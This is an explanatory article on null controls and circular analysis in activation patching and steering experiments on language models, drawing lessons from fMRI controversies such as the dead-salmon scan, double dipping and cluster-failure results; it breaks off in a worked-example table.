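# Null controls and circularity in activation patching and steering experiments

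## What do patching and steering experiments measure, and what is a control for?

Activation patching and activation steering are experimental methods for studying trained neural networks, mainly the large language models behind chatbots. In both, a researcher changes some of the numbers that the network computes between input and output, lets the rest of the computation run, and records how the output changes. Researchers mostly use patching to find the parts of a network that produce a behaviour. They use steering to alter behaviour, for example to reduce how much a model flatters its users, but they also treat successful steering as evidence about how the model represents flattery. Both methods belong to mechanistic interpretability, the study of how a network's internal workings produce its behaviour.

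A changed output shows that the intervention did something, but not that it worked for the reason the researcher had in mind, because almost any large enough disturbance can change a network's output. A null control is a second intervention that is as similar as possible to the first but lacks the property under test. If copying a "Paris" activation changes the answer, and copying an unrelated activation changes it just as much, the experiment has shown nothing specific to Paris. Circularity is a separate problem that arises when a researcher tries many interventions and reports the largest effect as the result, even though part of that effect is luck.

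### Inside a transformer

Nearly all of this work concerns transformers, the architecture of today's language models. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each into a vector, a long list of numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. GPT-2 small, an old OpenAI model that interpretability researchers still use as a test bed, has 12 layers; Llama 2 7B Chat, from Meta, has 32, with 4,096 numbers in each vector. Every layer contains attention heads, which carry information from earlier token positions to later ones, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which transforms the vector at each position separately. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write the work of a layer as a sum, leaving out a rescaling step:

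new vector = old vector + attention output + MLP output

The model keeps a vector at each token position, called the residual stream, and every layer reads from it and adds to it. An activation is the value of this vector at one layer and position. After the last layer, the model converts the vector into a score, called a logit, for each token in its vocabulary. The token with the highest logit is the most probable next token.

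### Patching one activation

A competent model continues the prompt "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris" and the prompt "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) describes an activation patching experiment as three runs of the model.

1. In the clean run the model processes the Eiffel Tower prompt, and the researcher stores the activations.
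2. In the corrupted run it processes the Colosseum prompt, and the researcher records the output.
3. In the patched run it processes the Colosseum prompt again, but at one chosen place the researcher overwrites the activation with the stored one from the clean run. All later steps compute from the new value.

In *PatchLens*, a teaching tool, Lincroft, Chan and colleagues (2026) copy the layer-20 activation at "Tower" from one prompt into a prompt about the Colosseum, and the prediction changes from "Rome" to "Paris". The copied activation therefore carried enough of the difference between the prompts to switch the answer.

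The usual yardstick is the logit difference, here the logit of "Paris" minus the logit of "Rome". Zhang and Nanda rescale it so that 0 means no change from the corrupted run and 1 means a full return to the clean run:

recovery = (patched − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted)

If, for example, the logit difference is +4 in the clean run, −3 in the corrupted run and +0.5 in the patched run, then recovery is (0.5 + 3) / (4 + 3) = 0.5. The patch moved the logit difference halfway from its corrupted value to its clean value. Recovery can also be below 0 or above 1, and Barez and colleagues note that it becomes erratic when the clean and corrupted runs barely differ.

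A patch can score well on recovery without carrying any information about Paris. Suppose, with the same numbers, that it only disrupts the computation and leaves the model indifferent between the two cities. The logit difference is then 0, and recovery is 3/7, or 0.43. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) warns of this problem. The corrupted run strongly favors the wrong answer, so indiscriminate damage weakens that preference and raises the score. The paper advises checking the two answers separately. Damage does not raise the probability of "Paris" in this way, but probabilities distort effect sizes, because adding 2 to a logit can raise a probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on where it started.

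In practice, researchers repeat the patch for every layer, position or head, and average the results over many prompt pairs. GPT-2 small has 12 layers with 12 heads each, so a sweep over its heads alone yields 144 recovery values, and researchers will report the largest few.

### Restoring a behaviour, removing it, and circuits

The Eiffel Tower experiment tests whether a clean activation is sufficient to restore a behaviour in a corrupted run. Researchers can also copy a corrupted activation into the clean run to test whether the original activation is necessary for the behaviour. Heimersheim and Nanda use a toy example to show that the two tests can give different results. If component C switches on only when A and B are both on, restoring A alone doesn't switch C on, because B is still corrupted, but corrupting A alone switches C off. If either A or B is enough to switch C on, restoring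 A alone switches C on, but corrupting A alone has no effect on C, because B is still on.

Ablation removes a component's output without using a second prompt. The researcher replaces the output with zeros, or with its average over some set of texts (mean ablation), and checks how the model's behavior changes. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) used averages because zeros gave noisy results. Zero is an arbitrary value for a network whose later layers may rely on the average output.

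Their study also supplies the standard example of a circuit, a subset of a network's components or connections said to carry out a behaviour. The task was to finish sentences in which two people, say Mary and John, go somewhere together and John then gives something to a person still to be named; the sensible next word is "Mary". GPT-2 small prefers the right name, with a mean logit difference of 3.56 over 100,000 sentences. Wang and colleagues attributed the behaviour to 26 attention heads. When they ablated the attention heads outside this circuit, the logit difference stayed within 0.46 of the original, so the circuit kept 87% of the performance. That is its faithfulness: how well a circuit reproduces the full network's behaviour when everything outside it is ablated. (They left the MLPs alone, so "everything" here means attention heads.)

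A circuit can score well on faithfulness and still leave out heads that can do the task. When Wang and colleagues knocked out all the heads that normally write the answer, the logit difference fell by only 5%, because other heads compensated. Yet a smaller circuit without those backup heads scored about as well on faithfulness as the full 26-head circuit.

### Steering with contrastive activation addition

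Steering adds to an activation instead of replacing it. A common recipe is contrastive activation addition (CAA), which Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, applied to the Llama 2 Chat models. They begin with pairs of texts that differ only in a final answer letter. One question asks the model whether it consents to a change that would make it speak in more slang; (A) is yes and (B) is no. For corrigibility, the readiness to accept correction, the positive text ends in A and the negative text in B. The steering vector v is the mean difference between the two activations at that letter, over N pairs:

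v = (1/N) × Σ (positive activation − negative activation)

While the model writes its answer, the researcher adds a multiple of v to the residual stream x at one layer, at every position after the prompt:

new x = x + αv

The coefficient α sets the strength of the steering, and its sign determines whether the steering is meant to increase or decrease the behaviour. The experimenter also chooses the layer. Panickssery and colleagues tried every layer with coefficients of −1 and +1 and found that effects in the 7-billion-parameter model were strongest around layer 13. The layer, coefficient and sign together make up the operating point.

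One of two common ways to score the outcome is to ask multiple-choice questions and average the probability that the model assigns to the answer matching the behaviour. On 50 questions not used to build the vector, the 13-billion-parameter model's corrigibility score was 0.57 without steering, 0.83 with a coefficient of +1 and 0.45 with −1. Adding the vector for sycophancy, the tendency to flatter, barely changed that behaviour's score, which fell from 0.63 to 0.60 instead of rising.

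The other way is to let the model write freely and have a second language model, the judge, grade the text. Panickssery and colleagues used GPT-4 and a scale from 1 to 10. *How Far Can You Steer?* (Raj, 2026) applied CAA to four models of 7 to 8 billion parameters and used GPT-5.6 Sol with a scale from 0 to 4, hiding from the judge which answers came from a steered model. Multiple-choice and free-text scores can disagree. Raj's hallucination vectors had passed selection on multiple-choice questions, but in free text the hallucination grade averaged 1.86 without steering and about 2.08 with steering in either direction. Subtracting a vector that controlled hallucination should lower the grade. A rise in both directions looks more like damage from the perturbation itself, although the free-text test included no random perturbations that could confirm this.

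### Rival explanations of a changed output

General disturbance is the most obvious alternative explanation for any patching or steering result, since another change of the same size at the same place might have had as large an effect. A control tests this by making such changes. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Sequential Activation Patching* (2026) describes a control that patches randomly generated activations into the attention heads, and *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026) applies the same logic to ablation in a vision model. For circuits, Barez and colleagues recommend a comparison with random sets of components of matched size. Such a test can strengthen a claim. In *Refit the Probe*, Jiang (2026) deleted from two pretrained models the directions that let a simple classifier read off a task variable, and the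 models lost 0.71 and 0.89 of their relative accuracy. They lost less than 0.03 when Jiang deleted the same number of random directions instead.

Sometimes the scores help distinguish a steering effect from mere disruption of the model. In the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 model, adding Panickssery and colleagues' survival-instinct vector raised the score from 0.35 to 0.63. A model so disrupted that it guessed between the two answer letters would score 0.5, so guessing could account for more than half of that rise. But subtracting the vector lowered the score to 0.28, further from 0.5, which guessing cannot explain.

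An effect can also look large because it was the luckiest of many candidates. Zhang and Nanda count a head as detected if its effect lies two standard deviations from the mean effect. If all 144 effects in GPT-2 small were normally distributed noise, about six or seven heads would still pass. Noise is unlikely to explain their result, because every head they detected belonged to the circuit that Wang and colleagues had already described. A control for luck has to account for the search. The researcher can either put the null interventions through the same selection or measure the selected intervention on held-out data, meaning data that informed no choice about the intervention. The chain-of-thought control repeats the selection with random activations. It ranks the heads by how well those activations happened to work in them, then patches the best ones together. Panickssery and colleagues'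 50 questions were only partly held out, because they were not used to make the vector but were used to choose the layer. Brain-imaging researchers call selecting and measuring an effect on the same data circular analysis, or double dipping.

Confounds are harder to see. The Eiffel Tower and the Colosseum are in different countries as well as different cities, and when Lincroft and colleagues decoded the layer-20 activation at "Tower" into words, "France" came first and "Paris" third. The patch may therefore change the country, with later layers supplying the capital. Patching from a French landmark outside Paris would help test this. In CAA, the answer letter is an obvious possible confound. Panickssery and colleagues could always separate the activations by whether they came from an A or a B, so a dataset whose positive answers were mostly A would yield a vector that is partly about the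 letter A. Comparing it with random directions would not reveal the problem, because a confounded vector will outperform them too. A control has to vary the possible confound independently of the target. *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* (2026) does this by copying activations from a prompt that follows the same rule with entirely different tokens, so any effect that remains cannot depend on the particular tokens.

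The remaining rival explanation is that the intervention works through a pathway the network does not normally use. An intervention can produce activations that never occur in ordinary operation, and these can switch on parts of the network that otherwise play no role in the behaviour. Jiang cites a 2024 result by Makelov and colleagues in which patching changed the output as if a feature had changed, but the effect ran through a dormant parallel pathway. To check for this, researchers can compare patched activations with the network's undisturbed activity. The software library *reward-lens* (2026) measures how far each patched activation lies from the component's normal range and marks distant ones as suspect if they also have a sizeable effect.

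### Null distributions and the Monte Carlo p-value

A single control may itself be a fluke, so researchers draw many, repeat the analysis on each, and collect the results. Their spread is the null distribution: the range of results to expect when the claimed effect is absent. Two summaries follow from it. The effect size is how far the observed result exceeds the typical null result, in the units of the experiment. The p-value is the probability of a result at least this large if the intervention under test were no different from the controls. With B null draws, the Monte Carlo p-value is

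p = (1 + number of null draws at least as large as the observed value) / (B + 1)

The added 1 counts the observed result. If a steering vector were no different from its B controls, all B + 1 vectors would be draws from the same distribution, and each would have a 1/(B + 1) chance of producing the largest effect. *Exact testing with random permutations* (2014) applies the same reasoning to shuffled data. It includes the original order among the draws, so p is the fraction of all draws with a result at least as large as the observed one.

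With 20 draws, the p-value therefore cannot fall below 1/21, or about 0.048, however strong the effect. Reaching 0.01 takes at least 99 draws, and reaching 0.001 takes at least 999. Testing all 144 heads of GPT-2 small at an overall level of 0.05 with a Bonferroni correction means dividing the threshold by 144, so each head needs at least 2,879 draws to pass. Raj uses 20 draws for each type of control and so treats the comparison at each operating point as descriptive, not as a significance test.

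Leaving out the 1 raises the rate of false alarms, as *Permutation P-values Should Never Be Zero* (Phipson and Smyth, 2010) shows. With 20 draws, a nominal 5% test gives a false alarm in 2 cases out of 21, or 9.5%. In a study of 30,000 genes with 1,000 shuffles each, about 30 genes would have a p-value of exactly zero even if no gene had any effect, and no correction for multiple testing could remove them.

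A small p-value does not mean that an effect is large. Panickssery and colleagues' corrigibility vector raised the score by 0.26. If 20 random directions shifted the score by between −0.03 and +0.04, the vector would beat them all, giving a p-value of 0.048. A vector that raised the score by only 0.05 would also beat them all and have the same p-value, though its effect would be about a fifth as large.

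The meaning of the p-value also depends on how the researcher generated the controls (the null family). Random directions test whether the vector outperforms an arbitrary direction. Label-shuffled directions test whether the labelling of the examples matters. The researcher builds them from the same pairs as the vector, after randomly swapping which member counts as positive. A vector whose whole effect came from the letter A could pass both tests.

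## What did brain imaging learn about selecting and testing on the same data?

Brain-imaging researchers faced these problems long before anyone used activation patching on language models. They too searched thousands of locations with noisy measurements at each one, and around 2009 they began to debate publicly how many of their findings were artifacts of that search.

### One scan, tens of thousands of tests

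Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) tracks brain activity indirectly, through changes in blood oxygen. The scanner divides the head into small blocks called voxels and measures each one every two or three seconds. A whole-brain scan with voxels three millimetres wide contains roughly 50,000 of them, according to *Deficient approaches to human neuroimaging*.

The signal during a single task is hard to interpret because almost any task engages much of the brain. Whatever the experiment is about, the participant has to see the screen and press a button. Researchers therefore compare two conditions. A participant might alternate between reading words and looking at meaningless shapes, and the software tests at each voxel whether the signal differed between the two, producing a map with one test result per voxel.

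Early studies often called a voxel active if its p-value was below 0.001. *A Hitchhiker's Guide to Functional Magnetic Resonance Imaging* points out that 100,000 tests at that threshold would produce about 100 false positives. One common correction controls the familywise error rate, which is the chance of even one false positive anywhere in the brain. Another common but more lenient correction controls the false discovery rate, which is the expected share of false positives among the voxels that pass.

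### The dead salmon

In *Neural Correlates of Interspecies Perspective Taking in the Post-Mortem Atlantic Salmon*, Bennett, Baird and colleagues scanned a dead salmon to show what happens without a correction. They showed it photographs of people in social situations, asked it what emotion each person was feeling, and compared its signal during the photographs with its signal during rest. They counted a voxel as active if its p-value was below 0.001 and it belonged to a group of at least three such voxels.

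Bennett and colleagues reported in their 2009 poster that 16 of 8,064 voxels passed, and that some of them formed a cluster of 81 cubic millimetres inside the brain cavity. By chance alone, about eight voxels would have p-values below 0.001. The excess is unsurprising because neighbouring voxels share noise and the software blurs them together, so false positives tend to cluster. The three-voxel minimum therefore gave little protection. When the team applied either correction, no voxels remained, even after they relaxed the permitted error rate from 5% to 25%.

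The scan was a negative control, a case in which the effect is known to be absent. (Researchers have since made the same argument about neural networks, using networks with random weights instead of a salmon.) One scan can't show how many published findings are false, but Bennett and colleagues also counted how many studies had corrected for multiple comparisons. Of 490 fMRI studies published in five journals in 2008, 347 (71%) had. At one conference poster session, 9 of 42 had. In a later count of 241 studies from 2007 to 2012, cited in *An Updated Survey on Statistical Thresholding and Sample Size of fMRI Studies*, 41% reported no formal correction.

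### Double dipping

Correcting for multiple comparisons would have prevented the false finding in the salmon, but it does not prevent a second error, which can occur even when the brain region is real and the researcher found it with a properly corrected test. Suppose a researcher searches for voxels that respond more to faces than to houses, then averages the signal in those voxels over the same scans to report how much more they respond to faces. The voxels were selected partly because their noise happened to favour faces, and the average includes that same noise.

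In *Circular analysis in systems neuroscience*, Kriegeskorte, Simmons and colleagues (2009) measured the error from selecting and testing on the same data, using a simulation where they knew the true responses. They simulated a brain of 18,000 voxels in which a block of 100 responded equally to conditions A and B and not at all to C and D. After adding noise, they searched for voxels with a higher signal in A than in D, correcting for the number of tests. The search found the right region, but voxels at its edge were more likely to be selected if their noise was high during A, while noise during B had no effect on selection. When the researchers compared A with B in the selected region, where the true difference was zero, the result was significant at the 5% level in 20 of 100 simulations and at the 1% level in 9.

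Another of their examples shows how easily a researcher who is trying to avoid the error can make it without noticing. In a real experiment, people looked at pictures of objects and judged either whether each object was animate or whether it was pleasant. Kriegeskorte and colleagues wanted to know whether activity in one part of the brain revealed the type of object and the judgement being made. They trained a classifier on the odd-numbered scanning runs and tested it on the even-numbered ones. Accuracy was above 90% for both questions, against 50% for guessing. They then ran the same analysis on random numbers, and accuracy was just as high.

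The researchers had separated the training and test runs only after using all the runs to choose which voxels the classifier would see, so they chose voxels whose noise happened to agree between the two sets. Once they chose the voxels without the test runs, accuracy fell to chance on the random numbers and for the judgement in the real data. Accuracy for the type of object fell to about 75% but remained significant. Circularity had inflated one real finding and produced a false one, and no one could tell from the original results which was which.

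One apparent way out is to select on one quantity and test another. A researcher might pick voxels with a high total response, A + B, and then test the difference, A − B. Whether this works depends on the design. If each trial has noise variance σ², and there are n_A trials of one condition and n_B of the other, then the errors in the sum and the difference have covariance

σ²/n_A − σ²/n_B

which is zero only when the numbers of trials are equal. With 40 trials of A and 10 of B it is −0.075σ². Voxels with a high sum will then tend to have a difference that is too low, because B's average is noisier and lucky noise in B does more to get a voxel selected. (This assumes independent trials. Successive fMRI measurements resemble one another, which can leave a small bias even in a balanced design.)

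Kriegeskorte and colleagues also checked all 134 fMRI papers published in 2008 in five leading journals, including *Nature* and *Science*. They found at least one circular analysis in 57 of them, or 42%, and could not tell whether another 20 contained one. They did not conclude that the 57 papers were wrong, since the affected analysis may have been a side issue or the distortion may have been small.

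### Correlations that looked too high

The more public dispute was about studies linking personality to brain activity. In several prominent studies, researchers scanned a small group of people, gave them a questionnaire, and found voxels where activity correlated with questionnaire scores across people. One study of 13 people reported a correlation of 0.88 between distress at social rejection and activity in the anterior cingulate cortex. Another reported 0.96 between proneness to anxiety and the response of a visual area to angry speech.

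Vul, Harris and colleagues (2009), in *Puzzlingly High Correlations in fMRI Studies of Emotion, Personality, and Social Cognition*, argued that such numbers should hardly ever occur. (The paper had circulated under the title "Voodoo Correlations in Social Neuroscience", which did not calm anyone down.) Their argument rests on reliability, the degree to which a measure agrees with itself when someone takes it again. Noise in either measure weakens the correlation between them:

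observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of A × reliability of B)

Vul and colleagues took 0.8 as a generous reliability for personality questionnaires and 0.7 for a voxel's activity. Even if the true correlation were 1, the expected observed correlation would then be √(0.8 × 0.7), or about 0.75. This ceiling depends on those two estimates, and one of the studies they cite found fMRI reliabilities from 0.23 to 0.93. The ceiling also applies only to the expected value, so a small sample can exceed it by chance. Still, the many published correlations above 0.75 needed an explanation.

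Vul and colleagues collected 55 articles with 274 significant correlations and asked the researchers how they had calculated them. Fifty-three replied. In 28 cases, the team had correlated every voxel with the questionnaire, kept the voxels with high correlations, and reported those correlations from the same data. Vul and colleagues ran this procedure on pure noise, with 10 simulated people and 10,000 voxels, and it produced good-looking scatterplots. With so few people, a voxel needs a correlation above 0.7 to pass a threshold of p < 0.01, so the procedure could only return high correlations.

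The same selection can create a false contrast between groups. One study of jealousy picked a voxel in the insula because its activity correlated with jealousy in men, and a voxel in a second region because its activity correlated with jealousy in women. The correlation in the insula was 0.88 in men and −0.03 in women, while in the second region it was 0.88 in women and −0.07 in men. Because selection inflated the correlation only for the sex used to pick each voxel, the results looked like a striking sex difference.

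### Was the inference valid anyway?

Lieberman, Berkman and Wager (2009), in *Correlations in Social Neuroscience Aren't Voodoo*, replied that Vul and colleagues had misdescribed the method. They argued that the search across the brain was a valid test, and that the correlation reported afterwards only described what the test had found. They accepted that such correlations are biased upwards, but estimated the bias at about 0.12 from the gap between the circular and non-circular correlations that Vul and colleagues had collected. In their simulation, noise alone rarely produced large correlations in samples of typical size.

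This is partly right. A properly corrected search can establish that a correlation is not zero, as Vul and colleagues conceded in their *Reply to comments on "Puzzlingly high correlations in fMRI studies"* (2009). But researchers had treated the size of the correlation as more than a description. In a 2005 paper, Lieberman and his co-authors compared a circular brain correlation with an ordinary questionnaire correlation and concluded that the brain measure explained 74% of the variance and the questionnaire 16%. This comparison makes sense only if both numbers estimate the real strength of a relationship.

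The 0.12 figure isn't a safe estimate of the bias either. Journals prefer significant results, so the non-circular correlations had been filtered too. The only reanalysis that Vul and colleagues knew of found a larger gap. A correlation of about 0.81 fell to about 0.56 when it was estimated from separate data, which reduced the variance explained from 66% to 31%. One reanalysis can't establish the typical bias, but 66 of the 78 correlations above Vul and colleagues' ceiling came from circular analyses.

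Some of the searches also failed to control false positives, so the defence that the search was a valid test did not cover them. Several papers had treated ten adjacent voxels, each with p < 0.005, as sufficient protection against false positives, and one put the false-positive probability per voxel below one in a million. When Vul and colleagues simulated that paper's settings, pure noise produced a qualifying cluster in nearly every run.

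### Low power inflates effects without any circularity

Yarkoni (2009) raised a different objection in *Big Correlations in Little Studies*, agreeing that the correlations were inflated but blaming low statistical power. Power is the probability that a study will detect an effect that really exists. Yarkoni imagined a researcher who follows Vul and colleagues' advice by choosing ten brain regions in advance by anatomy. The true correlation in every region is 0.4, the study has 20 people, and the threshold is p < 0.005 to allow for ten tests.

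Power is then only 13%, so on average 1.3 of the ten regions will be significant. With 20 people, a correlation must reach about 0.6 to be significant, so no significant correlation can be close to the true one. In Yarkoni's simulation the significant correlations averaged 0.69, which overestimates the true correlation by more than 70%, even though the researcher chose the regions without looking at the outcome.

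This is effect inflation, or the winner's curse. It occurs whenever a noisy estimate must pass a threshold before anyone reports it, and lower power makes it worse. Independent data keep an estimate unbiased only if the researcher would have reported it whatever its size. Vul and colleagues answered that circular analysis applies the same selection on a larger scale, because a voxel search automatically discards tens of thousands of results, while a journal or researcher may discard a few. Larger studies in their collection also reported smaller correlations, whether or not the analysis was circular, which supports Yarkoni's point about sample size. In one pair of studies that Yarkoni describes, correlations of −0.63 to −0.84 among 14 people shrank to −0.28 among 53.

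Low power can also make an effect look more selective than it is. Suppose a region's true correlation is 0.5 with one trait and 0.3 with another. With 20 people and a 5% threshold, Yarkoni calculates a 62% chance of detecting the first correlation and a 24% chance of detecting the second. The study may well detect only the first and report that the region is specific to that trait.

Button and colleagues argued in *Power Failure* (2013), a paper on neuroscience as a whole, that low power also reduces the chance that a significant finding is true. Suppose 100 of 1,000 hypotheses are correct, and each is tested at the 5% level. The 900 wrong ones yield 45 false positives whatever the power. At 80% power, the correct ones yield 80 true positives, so 64% of the significant findings are true. At 13% power, they yield 13, and only 22% of the findings are true.

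For a true correlation of 0.1, a single test at the 5% level needs about 780 people to reach 80% power, and a test at p < 0.001 needs about 1,700. Marek, Tervo-Clemmens and colleagues (2022) give the same order of magnitude in the title of their paper, *Reproducible brain-wide association studies require thousands of individuals*. Using very large imaging datasets, they found that links between brain measures and complex traits were so weak that small studies had reported inflated effects, which often failed to replicate.

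The figure does not apply to all brain imaging. Spisak, Bingel and Wager (2023) replied in *Multivariate BWAS can be replicable with moderate sample sizes* that models combining signals from many regions can replicate with far fewer people than tests of one location at a time. Comparisons between two tasks within the same person also have much more statistical power than correlations across people. With 20 people and a threshold of p < 0.001, Yarkoni estimates about 40% power to detect a large within-person effect and 2.6% power to detect a roughly equivalent correlation.

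### Permutation baselines and the cluster failure

Everything so far assumes that p-values are accurate. For fMRI, that depends on knowing how noise is correlated across the brain. Neighbouring voxels have similar signals, so a Bonferroni correction that treats them as separate tests is too strict. Many researchers instead marked every voxel above a first threshold and tested whether any connected cluster was larger than noise would produce.

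The main software packages judged whether a cluster was significant using a formula that relied on assumptions about how similarity between voxels fades with distance. A permutation test needs no such formula. To compare two groups of people, the researcher shuffles the group labels, repeats the whole analysis, records the largest cluster anywhere in the brain, and does this many times. A cluster in the unshuffled data is significant at the 5% level if it is larger than 95% of those maxima. Because each maximum comes from a search of the whole brain, the null distribution already accounts for the number of places examined, and no separate correction is needed.

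Shuffling has an assumption of its own, called exchangeability. If the claimed effect is absent, rearranging the labels must leave the joint probability distribution of the data unchanged:

P(y₁, …, yₙ) = P(y_π(1), …, y_π(n)) for every permitted rearrangement π

Group labels meet this condition if the two groups have the same distribution when there is no effect. Successive scans of one person do not, because each measurement resembles the one before it. Shuffling the scans destroys that resemblance, so the null distribution describes noise that the scanner doesn't produce. If each person supplies a pair of measurements, the researcher has to swap labels only within pairs. When a study tests whether a single group's average differs from zero, there are no labels to swap, so researchers randomly flip the signs of people's results, which requires noise that is symmetric around zero.

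Eklund, Nichols and Knutsson (2016), in *Cluster failure*, compared the two approaches on real brain scans of people at rest. They ran 3 million group analyses as if the people had been doing a task. Since there was no task, every significant result was false, and a method set to a familywise error rate of 5% should have found a significant result in 5% of analyses. The formulas in the software packages SPM, FSL and AFNI gave false positives in fewer than 5% of analyses when testing single voxels, but in many more when testing clusters, up to 70% in the worst settings. The cluster rates were high mainly because the similarity between voxels did not fade with distance in the way the formulas assumed. The permutation method's rate stayed close to 5% for both voxels and clusters.

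The 70% rate is the share of analyses of pure noise that contained at least one false cluster, not the share of published clusters that are false. Many readers took the paper as a verdict on the entire field. *Errata for Cluster failure* (2016) reworded the claim so that it questioned "a number of fMRI studies" and applied mainly to weakly significant results. *Cluster failure revisited* (2018) returned to critics' objections, tried further task designs, and examined the effect of physiological noise.

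The salmon study had shown that an uncorrected threshold fails to control false positives. *Cluster failure* showed that a widely accepted correction can fail too, and that researchers had to test it on real data with no effect to discover this.

### Seventy teams with the same data

These calculations all assume a single, fixed analysis. In practice, researchers choose how much to blur the images, how to handle head movement, which threshold to use, and much else. If they choose whichever version looks best, they are doing another search, and none of the software's corrections account for it.

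*Statistical inference for same data meta-analysis in neuroimaging multiverse analyzes* describes a 2020 study in which Botvinik-Nezer and colleagues tested how much these decisions matter. They gave 70 teams the same scans of 108 people making risky choices. Each team had to answer nine yes-or-no questions about whether a particular brain region showed significant activity. The teams analysed the data in different ways and disagreed on some of the answers. Such disagreement can arise even if nobody fishes for a result, and differences between samples cannot explain it because there was only one sample.

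Suppose a researcher tried 24 analyses on data with no effect and reported the best. If the analyses were independent, the chance of at least one significant result at the 5% level would be 1 − 0.95²⁴, or 71%. Analyses of the same scans overlap heavily, so the real chance is lower, by an amount that depends on the choices involved. In *HCP Multi-Pipeline*, Germani, Fromont and colleagues (2025) released a dataset for studying how results vary between analyses, with results from 24 typical analyses of 1,080 people. They describe the root causes of this variation as an open question.

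### What the field changed

The standard remedy for double dipping is held-out data. Kriegeskorte and colleagues suggest choosing voxels on the odd-numbered runs and measuring the effect on the even-numbered ones. Cross-validation wastes less data, because each part serves in turn as the test set, but the researcher must choose the voxels again for each split, using only the data outside the test set. Otherwise the analysis repeats the error made with the 90% classifier.

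Which data to hold out depends on the claim. A second run from the same people can test whether an effect recurs in them, but testing whether it holds for others requires new people. Vul and colleagues had recommended splitting the data by run, but after the replies they accepted that a split by person might be necessary.

Researchers can also avoid selecting on the outcome by fixing a region by anatomy or a separate experiment before they look at the questionnaire scores, or by reporting the corrected whole-brain map and leaving out the second calculation. The Organization for Human Brain Mapping now warns against double dipping in its reporting guidance, and *Phase-Amplitude Coupling and Phase Synchronization*, a study of memory, cites that warning as its reason for analysing the whole brain instead of preselected regions. The main remedies for low power are larger samples and more efficient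 designs, and the main remedy for analyst variation is to run many defensible analyses and report them together.

Splitting the data does not fix every form of circularity. Rubinov (2023), in *Circular and unified analysis in network neuroscience*, estimates that more than 3,000 studies of brain networks over a decade may have presented known facts as new discoveries, because they did not test their hypotheses against models that already included those facts. Such results can replicate perfectly in held-out data. Rubinov proposes using a stronger null model that includes what is already known, and counting only what that model cannot reproduce as a discovery.

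## Where does circularity enter a patching or steering experiment, and how large is the bias?

A sweep over attention heads is much like a search over voxels, because the researcher measures an effect at every location and reports the largest. Heimersheim and Nanda distinguish exploratory patching, which looks for components and generates hypotheses, from confirmatory patching, which checks a proposed circuit. Circularity arises when researchers use the same prompts for both. This is easy to do by accident, because researchers choose many things besides the location by looking at results.

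### Choices that can leak

Circularity enters most obviously through the choice of layer, head and token position. A finer search offers more chances for a lucky result. For example, GPT-2 small has 144 attention heads but 36,864 MLP neurons.

Patching every component of a large model takes a lot of compute, so researchers often draw up a shortlist with attribution patching, which estimates all the effects at once from gradients. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, trace most of its error to nonlinear responses in later layers, which a linear estimate ignores. The shortlist can therefore rank heads wrongly. Exact patching corrects the effect sizes of the heads on the list, but it cannot recover omitted heads. If it uses the same prompts, its measurements also retain the chance variation that helped some heads make the list.

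The search is larger still with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites an activation as a sum of a few directions (features) from a dictionary of thousands. To steer towards a concept, a researcher looks for a feature that responds to it. Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) did this in *AXBENCH*, a benchmark of steering methods, using 144 labelled texts per concept, half of which contained it. They picked the feature with the highest AUROC, the probability that a text with the concept activates the feature more than a text without it. A meaningless feature should score 0.5, but with 144 texts the standard error is about 0.05, and the best of 16,000 independent meaningless features would reach about 0.69. The selected features averaged 0.917 on separate texts, so they did detect their concepts, but they steered no better than features picked by their published descriptions, scoring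 0.157 against 0.165 on a scale from 0 to 2.

For steering, researchers also search over coefficients and signs. *SteeringSafety* (2025) tries every second layer in the middle of the model with whole-number coefficients from −3 to 3, which comes to about 60 combinations in a 32-layer model. Accepting either sign after seeing the scores gives a useless vector two chances to look useful. (*SteeringSafety* makes these choices on separate validation data, so its search does not leak into its results.)

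Many studies keep only the prompts that the model already answers correctly, since the others contain no behaviour to trace. This selection can bias the result. *Ten common statistical mistakes to watch out for* describes the same problem with an example from neuroscience. If researchers sort neurons by their activity before a treatment, the ones that started low will tend to rise afterwards, even if the treatment does nothing. Now suppose a model can't do the task and prefers one name over the other for irrelevant reasons. It will be right on about half the prompts, and if researchers keep only that half, the selection guarantees a positive average logit difference. Any patch that disrupts the cause of that preference pulls the average back towards zero, as if it had removed an ability. New prompts do not help if they pass through the same filter. The researcher has to test a control patch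 under the same filter or report the unfiltered result.

Researchers also choose the metric. They can compute a logit difference, a probability and a rank from the same outputs and report whichever looks cleanest. For circuits, they also choose how much of the network to leave intact during the test. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) compared two versions of this test. The first kept only the connections that a search had selected, and the second kept every outgoing connection of any component that had at least one selected. The second, looser test raised apparent accuracy by up to 85 percentage points.

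New questions also don't remove circularity that enters through the judge's prompt. If a researcher rewrites the grading instructions until the grades look right on the steered outputs, the judge is fitted to that vector's quirks and will favour them on the test questions too. *Where Steering Signals Come From* (Ye, Ran and colleagues, 2026) compared different sources of activations for building steering vectors. Its main judge agreed with independent labels on 87% of 400 outputs, but when the outputs were rescored with a second judge, one source's success rate in a Llama model went from 12% to 59%. That source was still the weakest in all three models, but the absolute success rate depends heavily on the judge.

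### A worked example

Suppose that none of GPT-2 small's 144 heads has any effect on average. On a single prompt, patching a head still changes the logit difference, by an amount with mean zero and a standard deviation of 1 logit. With 50 prompts, the average for one head has a standard error of 1/√50, or 0.14 logits. The largest of 144 independent draws from a normal distribution lies on average 2.63 standard deviations above the mean, so

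expected effect of the best head = 2.63 × 0.14 = 0.37 logits

This is about a tenth of the 3.56-logit difference that Wang and colleagues measured for their whole name-completion task. A test that did not correct for the search would give the best head a p-value of about 0.004. If the researcher also accepted negative effects, the largest effect in either direction would average 0.41 in size.

The table repeats the calculation with more prompts, and with one head that has a real effect.

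| True effects | Prompts | Which head comes out on top | Its average measured effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 50 | an arbitrary one | 0.37 |
| none | 500 | an arbitrary one | 0.12 |
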